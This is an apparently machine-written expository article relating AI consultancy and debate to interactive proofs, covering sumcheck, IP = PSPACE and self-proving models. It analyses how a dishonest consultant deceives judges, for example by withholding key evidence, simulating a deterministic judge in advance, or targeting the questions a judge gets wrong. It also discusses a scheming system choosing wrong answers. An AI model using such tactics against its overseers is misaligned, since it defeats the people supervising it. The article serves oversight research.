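# Consultancy and debate as one-prover and multi-prover interactive proofs

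## Consultancy, debate and the terms of interactive proofs

Consultancy and debate are procedures that let a weaker judge, either a person or a small AI model, decide how much to believe a stronger AI system. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge questions it and then decides. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and one wins exactly when the other loses. Both are methods for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisors cannot settle alone.

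Complexity theory, which classifies computational problems by the resources needed to solve them, has studied a similar arrangement, the interactive proof, since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a party with little computing power questions a much more powerful one that may be lying, and theorems establish exactly which claims the weaker party can check this way. AI researchers use these theorems to reason about judges and the systems that argue before them. This works only as well as the terms of the two fields correspond, which they do closely but not completely.

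### One question, put both ways

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran both procedures on science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. The stories came from QuALITY, a dataset of hard reading-comprehension questions, and averaged about 27,700 characters. The experts in the main experiment were people, most of them from New York University's debate team, and they had the whole text. The judge saw only what the experts wrote and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as verbatim.

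In one story, "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to the Cubans, and the question is why. The right answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the debate, the side with the wrong answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer. The opponent replied that this conversation comes early in the story, and quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice lifted from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car. The judge noticed that nobody had contested the later evidence and ended the debate after three rounds, 99% sure of the right answer.

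Another judge considered the same question in a consultancy, where the consultant defended the wrong answer. The consultant repeatedly cited the "disturbance" line. The judge grew suspicious and asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the other side. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans were later arrested with the arms and said the scapegoat reading was hard to argue for, but never mentioned the invoice in the stolen car. After eleven turns from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, adding that evidence might be hidden. In a further run, GPT-4 was the consultant and defended the right answer, which the judge accepted with 99% confidence.

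Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts by hand, so they show how each procedure can go and nothing about how often.

### Who picks the consultant's side

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, and they gave the consultant the wrong answer with probability one half. They did this partly for fairness. In a debate over two answers, the judge learns nothing from the fact that someone is defending an answer, and assigning the consultant's answer at random makes this true of consultancy too. They also meant the setup to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. Michael and colleagues grant that a model trained this way may well be right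 more than half the time.

Later experiments kept the rule and made it exact by running every question twice, once with the consultant on each side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots), as did Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that the even split probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a further critique from the same year, which proposes instead measuring how much a procedure rewards truth-telling over deception.

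Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed instead training the system to choose a side and justify it as convincingly as it can. If the best case for the right answer to a question convinces the judge more than the best case for the wrong one, even a scheming system that knows this has to argue for the right answer to earn a high score. If the two cases are equally convincing, the system can choose the wrong answer every time, while a consultant assigned a side at random still leaves the judge right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew the two cases were equally convincing should have tossed a coin instead of consulting an AI. That is fair, but the judge usually will not know whether they are.

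Kenton and colleagues approximated open consultancy without new runs by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The model's direct answer was correct on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of questions with no hidden text and 71% of questions involving images.

### Provers, verifiers and classes of problem

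The prover is the strong, untrusted party that argues for a claim, and the verifier is the limited party that decides whether to accept it. Completeness means that an honest prover gets a true claim accepted with high probability. The soundness error is the highest probability that any cheating prover has of getting a false claim accepted.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give an example in which an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. A schedule without conflicts always passes, so completeness is perfect. A schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever the system says, so the soundness error is at most 1 − 1/J. With 20 requirements this bound is 0.95, which is too high to be useful. Repeating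 the check with fresh random choices multiplies the bound by 0.95 each time, but getting it below 5% takes 59 checks, so the organiser would do better to check all 20 requirements. Interactive proofs become useful when the protocol makes a false claim fail a large share of the possible checks.

In the usual textbook definition, the verifier accepts true claims with probability at least 2/3, and the soundness error is at most 1/3. The exact figures matter little because the verifier can repeat the protocol and take the majority result.

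An oracle is a black box that one can query but not inspect. Khan and colleagues gave their experts a quotation tool that works like an oracle. It takes a string of text and reports only whether the string occurs in the story. In the theory of oversight, an oracle can also stand for a database, an experiment or human judgement.

Complexity classes group yes-or-no problems by how the resources needed to solve or check them grow with the length n of the input. Polynomial growth is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, while exponential growth is like 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n³ is a million steps and 2ⁿ is roughly 10³⁰.

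| Class | Problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Does a road map contain a route from one given town to another? |
| NP | A "yes" has a short proof, checkable in polynomial time | Can these talks fit these rooms and hours without a clash? (The timetable is the proof.) |
| PSPACE | Solvable in polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win at Go on an n × n board, with a polynomial limit on turns? |
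| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Can White force a win from a given position in chess on an n × n board, with no limit on moves? |
| NEXP | A "yes" has an exponentially long proof, checkable in exponential time | Can tiles of given patterns cover a floor of 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ squares so that touching edges match? |

Each class provably contains the one above it. P is in NP because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem itself. NP is in PSPACE because a computer can try every short proof in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE is in EXP because a machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many states, and if it runs for more steps than that, it is in a loop. EXP is in NEXP for the same reason P is in NP.

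Separations are much harder to prove. The time hierarchy theorems, which establish that enough extra time lets a computer solve strictly more problems, give P ≠ EXP and NP ≠ NEXP. Most complexity theorists believe that each class in the chain is strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved this for any step, or even ruled out P = PSPACE. Since P ≠ EXP, at least one of the three steps between P and EXP must be strict, but nobody knows which. This matters when ranking oversight procedures by class. If one procedure reaches PSPACE and another stops at NP, the advantage of the first rests on the very widely held but unproved conjecture that NP ≠ PSPACE.

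IP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time verifier can check by interacting with one prover. MIP is defined the same way, but with several provers that cannot communicate with each other.

### Where the comparison came from

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, began the practice of matching ways of training AI systems to complexity classes. They replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and put no limit on the computing power of the systems under training. A model that learns from the judge's own answers can then do what the judge can do, and they matched this to P. A single system that produces answers for the judge to check corresponds to NP, since a solution may be hard to find and still easy to check. Two systems that trade points and counterpoints for a polynomial number of turns correspond to PSPACE. (They also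 print the class of counting problems, #P, as strictly smaller than PSPACE. That strictness is another conjecture.)

A later blog post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, extended the list to other training schemes, again assuming a polynomial-time human and an optimal model. One commenter objected that people are nothing like the class P. A person can solve a small instance of an NP-complete puzzle but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, though that takes only polynomial time. Complexity classes describe how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, while a human judge has fixed and modest resources. Irving and colleagues themselves call their matching an analogy.

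The 2018 list also has no entry for a judge who questions a single system. In its one-system entry, which corresponds to NP, the system gives an answer with supporting evidence, and the judge checks it without asking questions. In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues described five years later, the judge does ask questions, so the right counterpart is an interactive proof with one prover. Zhang and colleagues explicitly make this comparison for a person reviewing one model's answer. Comparing PSPACE with NP therefore leaves open how debate compares with consultancy.

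### From acceptance rates to accuracy

Take questions with two possible answers, so that a judge who rejects the consultant's answer picks the other one. Let c be the probability that the judge accepts a consultant who is right, and s the probability that the judge accepts one who is wrong. Here c plays the part of completeness and s the part of soundness error. The judge is correct in the first case with probability c and in the second with probability 1 − s, and under even assignment each case has weight one half:

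accuracy = c/2 + (1 − s)/2

With c = 0.9 and s = 0.4 this is 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. Khan and colleagues define the accuracy of consultancy in the same way, as the mean over the two assignments. The numbers are plausible, since Michael and colleagues found that dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time and that overall accuracy was 74%.

The formula also equals 1/2 + (c − s)/2, so accuracy exceeds chance by half the gap between the two acceptance rates. Very different judges can have the same accuracy. A judge who accepts every right consultant and half the wrong ones scores 0.75, as does one who accepts half the right consultants and none of the wrong ones, but only the second judge's acceptance proves the answer is right. With c = 0.9 and s = 0.4, an accepted answer is right with probability 0.9/1.3, or about 69%.

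Now suppose the consultant chooses its own side, and chooses correctly 88% of the time. If c and s stayed the same, accuracy would rise to 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.6, or about 0.86. All of the gain would come from the consultant's good behaviour, which oversight is supposed to check, rather than from better judging. In practice, s does change. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against mistaken consultants in the open version than in the assigned one, and they suspect that the questions a model gets wrong by itself are harder than average.

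For debate, the matching quantity is simpler. It is the judge's accuracy, meaning the probability that the side with the right answer wins. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) write debate as a game in which one player's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts the claim and the other's is one minus that probability. Splitting the result by whether the claim is true still gives the same formula, but the meaning of s changes, because in consultancy only the judge's questions keep s low, whereas in debate an opponent also works to keep it low.

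A commenter on Roger's post used the square root of 3 to illustrate the difference between consultancy and debate. A capable system can write a plausible argument that the number is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who sees these arguments in separate consultancies may accept both, so that c = s = 1 and accuracy is one half. In a debate, the judge has to compare the arguments and reject one, though the judge may still reject the correct one.

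### Averages, and judges that nobody designed

A soundness error is an upper bound that covers every false claim and every strategy a cheating prover might use. The s of an experiment is an average over the questions in a dataset, measured with whichever consultant the researchers ran. Suppose one judge has a 25% chance of error on every question, independently each time, while another is always right on three quarters of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both are 75% accurate. Taking the majority verdict of eleven runs on each question reduces the first judge's error to about 3% but leaves the second's at 25%. A dishonest system that learned which questions the second judge gets wrong could win on them every time.

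Irving and colleagues' own experiment shows some of this unevenness. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit a hidden image showed, revealing one pixel per turn to an image classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images, but the successful lies were concentrated around the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Zhang and colleagues avoid averages by bounding the chance of accepting each false claim separately, so anyone who applies their result must first justify a bound on how often each check accepts a falsehood.

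The other gap concerns where the judge comes from. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer. The theorist builds the judge to suit the problem. For a game of Go, the judge checks the rules and counts the score. Experiments start with the judge instead. In the digit experiment, Irving and colleagues trained the classifier beforehand on randomly chosen pixels and held it fixed while the players searched for their best moves. Michael and colleagues recruited people, and Kenton and colleagues used four existing language models. Researchers can still write the rules, certify quotations and tell judges what to look for, but they cannot specify what a judge will find convincing. Irving and colleagues describe a threshold of judging ability above which the limits of debate come mainly from the debaters,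 and they leave it to experiments to determine whether people are above it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust a particular judge, and a bad result with that judge does not disprove it.

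## What one prover can prove to a limited verifier

What a lone prover can prove depends on how the verifier questions it. If the verifier only reads a proof, or asks questions that the prover can foresee, the prover can prove exactly the statements in NP. With a verifier that asks random questions and calculates exactly, the class is PSPACE, which is also the class that Irving and colleagues found for debate.

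### Written proofs and foreseeable questions

For a problem in NP, the prover sends one short message, such as a timetable without clashes, and the verifier checks it. Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, say that this verifier may listen and verify but may not speak or toss coins.

Letting the verifier ask questions does not expand what a prover can prove to it if the verifier is deterministic, meaning that it uses no randomness. The claim and the answers so far then determine its next question, so a prover that knows the verifier's program can work out the whole conversation in advance and send it as a transcript. The verifier checks that each question is the one it would have asked and that the conversation ends in acceptance. The transcript is short because the verifier runs in polynomial time, which limits the length of the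 conversation. No such transcript exists for a false claim, since a prover that had one could give the same answers in a live conversation and convince the verifier.

By conversing with a deterministic verifier, a prover therefore cannot prove anything that it could not prove in writing, and the class is still NP. This result concerns only which claims a verifier can check, and a question the prover could have predicted may still save time in practice, for instance by showing which step the verifier doubts.

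Many claims seem to have no short written proof. A Princeton course chapter, *Interactive Proofs*, gives the example of proving that a logical formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no setting of its variables to true or false makes it true. A prover can show that a formula is satisfiable by sending one setting that works. The obvious way to prove unsatisfiability is to check all 2ⁿ settings of the n variables, and complexity theorists do not expect a short proof to exist in general. A verifier can still check such claims by asking the prover random questions.

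### Telling two graphs apart

The simplest example of what randomness adds uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours, but they are not isomorphic because only the hexagon is in one piece.

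To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover sends the relabelling. A direct proof that they are not would have to rule out every relabelling, and for 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. Nobody knows whether graph non-isomorphism is in NP. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, nevertheless gave an interactive proof for it:

1. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, relabels its points at random and sends the result.
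2. The prover replies with the graph it thinks the verifier chose.
3. The verifier accepts if the reply is right.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a sufficiently powerful prover can always work out which one was relabelled. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled graph carries no information about the coin flip. For example, randomly relabelling either of two differently labelled hexagons produces the same 60 labelled hexagons, each with equal probability. The prover can then only guess, and it is right half the time however much computing power it has. Over ten rounds with fresh coin flips, its chance of getting every answer right falls to 1/1024.

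The verifier sets a test to which it already knows the answer, so it doesn't have to tell the graphs apart itself. A host can test a supposed wine expert in the same way, by pouring two wines out of sight and asking which is which.

An interactive proof can go beyond NP only if it allows some risk of accepting a false claim. If the soundness error were zero, the prover could write down coin tosses that lead the verifier to accept, along with the resulting conversation, and this record would be a written proof. No such record would exist for a false claim, because no coin tosses would lead the verifier to accept it.

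### Private and public coins

The graph test fails completely if the prover can see the coin, so theorists call it a private-coin protocol. In a public-coin protocol, the prover sees every coin toss as it happens, and the verifier's messages consist only of random choices. Public-coin protocols are also commonly called Arthur–Merlin games, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation. Arthur is the verifier and Merlin is the all-powerful prover.

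Goldwasser and Sipser proved that any private-coin protocol has a public-coin replacement with two more rounds, so the graph test can work without secrecy. Their method turns the claim into one about the size of a set. The set contains every relabelled copy of either graph, paired with each of that copy's symmetries, meaning the relabellings that leave it unchanged. The hexagon has 60 copies with 12 symmetries each, and the two triangles have 10 copies with 72 symmetries each. Both give 720 pairs, as does any graph on six points. Two isomorphic graphs give the same 720 pairs, so the set has 1,440 pairs only if the graphs are not isomorphic.

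The prover now has to show that the set has 1,440 members rather than 720. The verifier openly picks a random rule that assigns each pair to one of 4,096 slots, and then a random slot. The prover must produce a pair that lands in that slot, and the relabelling that shows where the copy came from. It can do this at least 26% of the time if there are 1,440 pairs, and at most 18% of the time if there are 720. By repeating the test enough times, the verifier can tell the two cases apart.

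A verifier therefore does not need secrets, but it does need to make choices that the prover cannot know before committing itself. To verify anything outside NP, it probably also needs a number of rounds that grows with the size of the problem. Both graph protocols take a fixed number of rounds however large the graphs are, and under hardness assumptions that many complexity theorists find plausible, everything provable in a fixed number of rounds is in NP.

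### The sumcheck protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found the sumcheck protocol, which lets a prover convince a limited verifier of the sum of a polynomial over all ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1.

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial g(x, y) = x + y − xy has the same values as the formula "x or y". It is 0 when both variables are 0 and 1 in the other three cases. Its sum over the four settings is therefore 3, the number of settings that make the formula true. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101, a number from 0 to 100. The prover claims that the sum is 3.

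1. The prover leaves the first variable open and adds over the second: g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 1. It sends this polynomial. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum, and they do: 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and sends it. At 10 the prover's polynomial equals 11, so the prover is now claiming that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 11.
3. The prover sends g(10, Y) = 10 − 9Y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 1, which add up to 11 as required.
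4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. The prover's last polynomial gives 10 − 63 = −53, which is 48 modulo 101. The verifier now calculates g(10, 7) = 10 + 7 − 70 itself, also gets 48, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. It cannot send X + 1, because the values of that line at 0 and 1 add up to 3 and the verifier would reject. It has to send a line whose values there add up to 4, such as 2X + 1. Two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 numbers (these two agree only at 0), so the chance that the verifier picks a number where the false line matches the true one is at most 1/101.

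If the verifier picks 10, the prover is committed to the value 21, but the true value is 11. It needs a second false line, with values at 0 and 1 that add up to 21. It might send Y + 10, which agrees with the true line, 10 − 9Y, only at 0. When the verifier picks 7, the false line gives 17 but the verifier calculates 48, so the verifier rejects. The prover had two chances to escape detection, each with probability at most 1/101, so it succeeds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

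The same reasoning works for any number of variables. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) prove in *Delegating Computation* that the soundness error is at most md/|F|, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any one variable, and |F| is how many numbers the arithmetic uses. Replacing 101 with a large enough prime makes the error as small as one likes.

The verifier could have added the four values itself in the two-variable case, but 100 variables give about 10³⁰ values, and the verifier still needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial. The prime must then exceed 2¹⁰⁰ so that the count cannot wrap round, and a prime that large also makes the chance of error negligible. A prover that establishes a count of zero has proved the formula unsatisfiable. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a version of the soundness proof checked in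 the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

### From counting to PSPACE

To reach PSPACE, the prover has to handle claims in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. One such claim is that the first player can force a win at Go: there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move, and so on. In 1992, Shamir published a proof that a lone prover can establish any claim of this kind.

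The protocol translates these phrases into arithmetic as well. "For every y" becomes the product of the values at y = 0 and y = 1, which is 1 only if both are 1. "There is a y" becomes the "or" polynomial applied to the same two values. The prover then removes one variable per round, much as in sumcheck.

Each translated phrase can double the polynomial's degree in the remaining variables. After 50 phrases the degree could be 2⁵⁰, and the prover could never finish writing the polynomial down. The usual textbook remedy is to replace every power of a variable with the variable itself. This brings the degree back to one and, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, leaves the values at 0 and 1 unchanged. The verifier uses extra rounds of random testing to check that the prover made the replacement correctly.

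A single prover cannot prove statements outside PSPACE. The University of Washington lecture notes *permanent and interactive proofs* explain that a computer with polynomial memory can search through the possible conversations itself. It takes the prover's best reply at each turn, averages over the verifier's coin flips and reuses the same memory for each branch. This limit and its converse together give the theorem IP = PSPACE.

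For ordinary computational problems, then, one prover facing a well-designed verifier can prove everything that debate can in Irving and colleagues' analysis. So the gap between NP and PSPACE in their list is not a gap between consultancy and debate.

### What the verifier has to be able to do

The theorems about what a single prover can prove assume that the verifier meets certain conditions. The sumcheck protocol illustrates what happens when one of these conditions fails.

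The questions have to be unpredictable. If the prover knows in advance that the verifier will pick 10, it can falsely claim that the sum is 4 and send 86X + 60. Modulo 101, the values at 0 and 1 are 60 and 45, which add up to 4, so the first check passes. At X = 10 the polynomial equals 11, which is the true value, so the prover can answer every later question honestly and the verifier always accepts the false sum. A prover that learns the number only after sending its polynomial can't tailor the polynomial to that number.

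The verifier also has to evaluate the claim at points that mean nothing in the original problem. For example, "x or y" is about true and false, so setting x to 10 and y to 7 has no meaning there. If the verifier could use only 0 and 1, the prover could put the whole lie into a single setting of the variables and be honest about all the others. The verifier would find that setting one time in four with two variables, but only about once in a billion attempts with 30. Allowing other numbers makes the lie easier to find because a polynomial that is false at one 0/1 setting has to be false almost everywhere else too.

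This is easy for a verifier that has the formula, because it can translate the formula into a polynomial. It is harder when the claim depends on something that nobody can write as a formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract, where a human reader decides whether each passage is correct. The paper points out that the classical results assume a computation with an exact mathematical description, and that the methods do not carry over to computations that consult a black box such as a person's judgement.

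Finally, the verifier has to calculate without mistakes. Zhang and colleagues note that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. A person who made a mistake in 1% of rounds, and rejected whenever the numbers didn't match, would accept an honest prover in a 100-round protocol only about 37% of the time. People can delegate the arithmetic to a simple program if they trust the program and the translation of their question into a polynomial.

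### Proofs from provers with ordinary computing power

In the protocols of Lund and colleagues and of Shamir, even the honest prover needs more than polynomial time. This is expected for the hardest problems in PSPACE, but the prover needs just as much time for easy computations, so no real machine could act as the prover on a large input.

Goldwasser and colleagues removed this obstacle in work first presented in 2008. They subtitled it "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", after J. K. Rowling's word for people without magic, because their honest prover does not need unlimited computing power. A proof is doubly efficient when the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs far less time than the computation itself. The verifier could in principle do the whole computation without the prover's help. One of their examples is volunteer computing, in which a project sends pieces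 of a large calculation to strangers' computers. A dishonest volunteer could report that a stretch of radio data contains no signs of extraterrestrial intelligence without having analyzed it.

The protocol treats the computation as a circuit, in which each layer of gates adds and multiplies the results of the layer before. For each layer, a polynomial passes through the values of all its gates. A single wrong gate value changes most of the polynomial's values, so checking one random point is a strong test of the whole layer.

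The prover begins with a claim about the output. Sumcheck reduces this to a claim about the preceding layer's polynomial at two points, and a short exchange combines the two points into one. The parties repeat this layer by layer until they reach the input. The verifier can calculate the input's polynomial itself, so it can check the final claim without trusting the prover. Soundness holds against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, though an honest prover needs only an ordinary computer.

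For a circuit with S gates in d layers and an input of length n, the prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S. For a trillion gates in 100 layers, that polynomial involves only fixed powers of 100 and of about 40 (the base-2 logarithm of a trillion). The verifier saves the most time on computations that can be run largely in parallel. When each step depends on the one before, d is nearly as large as S and the verifier gains little.

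The circuit also needs a short description, because the verifier has no time to read a trillion gates. If there is no short description, the verifier can study the circuit beforehand and keep a brief summary, but it can use each summary for only one proof. Reusing a summary, even for a different input, destroys soundness.

Researchers have since built working systems based on this protocol and applied related ideas to other kinds of software. For example, *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive certification to a model checker, a program that tests whether a hardware or software design meets its specification.

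### Models that prove their answers

The honest provers in these theorems are programs that someone wrote. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) ask whether a trained model can serve as the honest prover instead. They call a model self-proving if it gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is right. A person writes the verifier and proves it sound beforehand, so soundness holds for every question and every prover. The model's rate of producing proofs that the verifier accepts, which Amit and colleagues call its verifiability, is an average over questions.

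If a model's verifiability is β and the verifier's soundness error is s, at least a fraction β − s of the model's answers are correct. The larger benefit is to the individual user, because a sound verifier tests the particular answer they receive. A user cannot tell from a benchmark score of 90% whether that answer is among the wrong 10%.

Their experiment used greatest common divisors. Suppose the model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. Its proof is the pair of numbers −1 and 3, and the verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The equation rules out a larger common divisor, because any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6. No proof can make the verifier accept a wrong answer, so the soundness error is zero.

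Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

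The model trained by plain imitation was nearly always right but could prove its answer only three times in five. The user therefore has to discard many correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, so in the terms of interactive proofs, completeness fails but soundness holds. Training the model on some of the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm closed most of the gap between how often it was right and how often it could prove it. Reinforcement learning also helped, but it took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for each of the imitation methods.

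The verifier in the experiment asks no questions and tosses no coins, so the protocol is an NP-style written proof. The definition and the training methods allow many rounds, and Amit and colleagues say that both apply to any problem with an interactive proof, including every yes-or-no problem in PSPACE. But the experiment's 96% is not evidence that models can learn to play the prover in a long protocol such as Shamir's.

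Amit and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. The guarantee carries over only when the program that gives the reward is sound, which a set of software tests is not if faulty code can pass it. Each skill also currently requires its own trained model, and someone has to write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out this second limit of self-proving models and explores trained verifiers. These could handle tasks for which no one can write a checking program, but they come without a proof that no prover can fool them.

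### Which consultancies the theory makes weak

A judge who reads the consultant's case and then decides is in the position of an NP verifier. So is a judge whose questions the consultant can predict, which may be true of many model judges. A judge model that always outputs its most probable next word is deterministic, so a consultant that knows the judge's prompt and can run a copy of the judge can simulate the entire conversation in advance. Training a consultant against one fixed judge also gives it practice with that judge's questions.

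Choosing the questions at random removes this weakness but does not by itself give the judge the power of sumcheck. The consultant who defended the wrong answer about "The Cool War" had to keep quiet about one invoice in a stolen car. It could have answered almost any other question about the story truthfully, so a random question would probably not have exposed the lie. In the sumcheck example, a false sum forces the prover to send a polynomial that is wrong for at least 100 of the verifier's 101 possible choices. Nobody knows how to encode the reading of a story so that one omission makes nearly all the answers wrong.

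When the claim is about a definite computation, such as what a given program outputs on given data, that encoding exists and the judge can catch a lie without a second system. A fair test of consultancy on such claims would give the judge a small trusted program to draw the random numbers and do the arithmetic. The judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies had only their own questions and the verified quotations, so their 74% accuracy is weak evidence of how a lone prover would do in such a test.

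## What a competing prover adds

A lone prover can establish any claim in PSPACE, but only to a judge that draws random numbers and evaluates polynomials. If a second prover argues the other side, the judge doesn't have to do either. It reads the debate, applies a fixed rule once and reaches the right answer, as long as the prover defending the true answer argues well enough.

### A game over a formula

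Irving and colleagues prove this with formulas in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. Suppose x, y and z can each be 0 or 1, and take the claim that there is an x such that for every y there is a z that makes this formula true: at least one of x and y is 1, and z differs from y. One debater, Alice, chooses the "there is" variables, x and z, and tries to make the formula true. Her opponent, Bob, chooses the "for every" variable, y, and tries to make it false. They choose in the order the variables appear, and each sees the earlier choices. The judge then evaluates the formula with the chosen values.

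Alice can always win this game. She sets x to 1, waits for Bob's y and gives z the opposite value. If the claim is instead that some x and z work for every y, Alice has to choose z before Bob chooses y, and Bob wins by setting y equal to z. The first claim is true and the second is false, so in both games the side that is right can force a win.

The same holds for every formula of this kind, which we can show by working backwards. Suppose only the last variable is left to set. If it is a "there is" variable, the remaining claim is true exactly when Alice has a winning choice, and if it is a "for every" variable, the claim is true exactly when Bob has none. The winner from each of these positions determines the winner one move earlier, and so on back to the start. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE reduces to deciding whether such a formula is true, so debate with a deterministic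 polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. It cannot decide any others, because a computer with polynomial memory can search the whole game one branch at a time.

If Alice and Bob each make 20 moves, the judge sees 40 values. To prove the same claim by writing out her strategy, Alice would have to cover every sequence of moves Bob might make. He chooses between 0 and 1 twenty times, so the strategy would have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, branches.

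Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither mentions the beaches or the option of Hawaii. A good debater would use her most damaging objection, so the better Alice debates, the stronger the evidence that the objections to Bali she left out are no more damaging than the passport.

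The result is much older than AI debate. In their 1981 paper *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied theoretical machines with two kinds of branching. At an existential branch, the machine accepts if at least one possible next step leads to acceptance, and at a universal branch, it accepts only if all of them do. Polynomial-time machines with only existential branches solve the problems in NP, and Chandra and colleagues proved that those with both kinds solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. A debate is a machine with both kinds, where Alice chooses at the existential branches and Bob at the universal ones.

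### The same class with an easier job for the judge

A lone prover also reaches PSPACE, so a second prover does not enlarge the class when the number of turns can grow with the problem. It probably does when the number of turns is fixed. Irving and colleagues match a two-turn debate to claims of the form "there is an x that no y refutes", and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Most theorists believe that each addition yields a larger class, whereas a lone prover limited to a fixed number of rounds probably cannot get beyond NP.

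A competing prover also changes the judge's job. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some limit. Suppose Alice claims there are seven below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to divide her total between the numbers 0–7 and 8–15. She says four and three. Bob knows that the second figure should be two, and disputes it.
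2. Alice divides her three into two for 8–11 and one for 12–15. Bob disputes the first figure, since only 11 is prime there.
3. Alice says that there is one prime in 8–9 and one in 10–11. Bob disputes 8–9.
4. Alice has to name the prime, and says it is 9. The judge checks that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

The judge has added a few small numbers and tested one number for primality. For a limit of 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 such rounds. In sumcheck, the judge catches a false total by turning the claim into a polynomial that is wrong almost everywhere and testing it at a random point. In the debate, the lie can be about a single number, because Bob leads the judge to it. The judge doesn't have to evaluate a formula at a point like x = 10, which means nothing in the original problem, and it does no harm if the debaters know the judge's whole rule. With a perfect opponent, the soundness error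 is also zero, which is impossible with a single prover for problems outside NP.

But suppose Bob had disputed the numbers 0–7 in the first round. Alice's figure there was correct, so she could have defended it honestly to the end and won with a false total. A proof with a lone prover guarantees that any cheating prover succeeds only rarely, whereas debate guarantees only that for every cheating prover there is an opponent who beats it. Someone still has to supply that opponent, which needs enormous computing power for the hardest problems in PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the original framework assumes the honest side can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps.

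Michael and colleagues' judges of "The Cool War" had an opponent to point out the invoice in the debate but not in the consultancy.

### Halving a disputed computation

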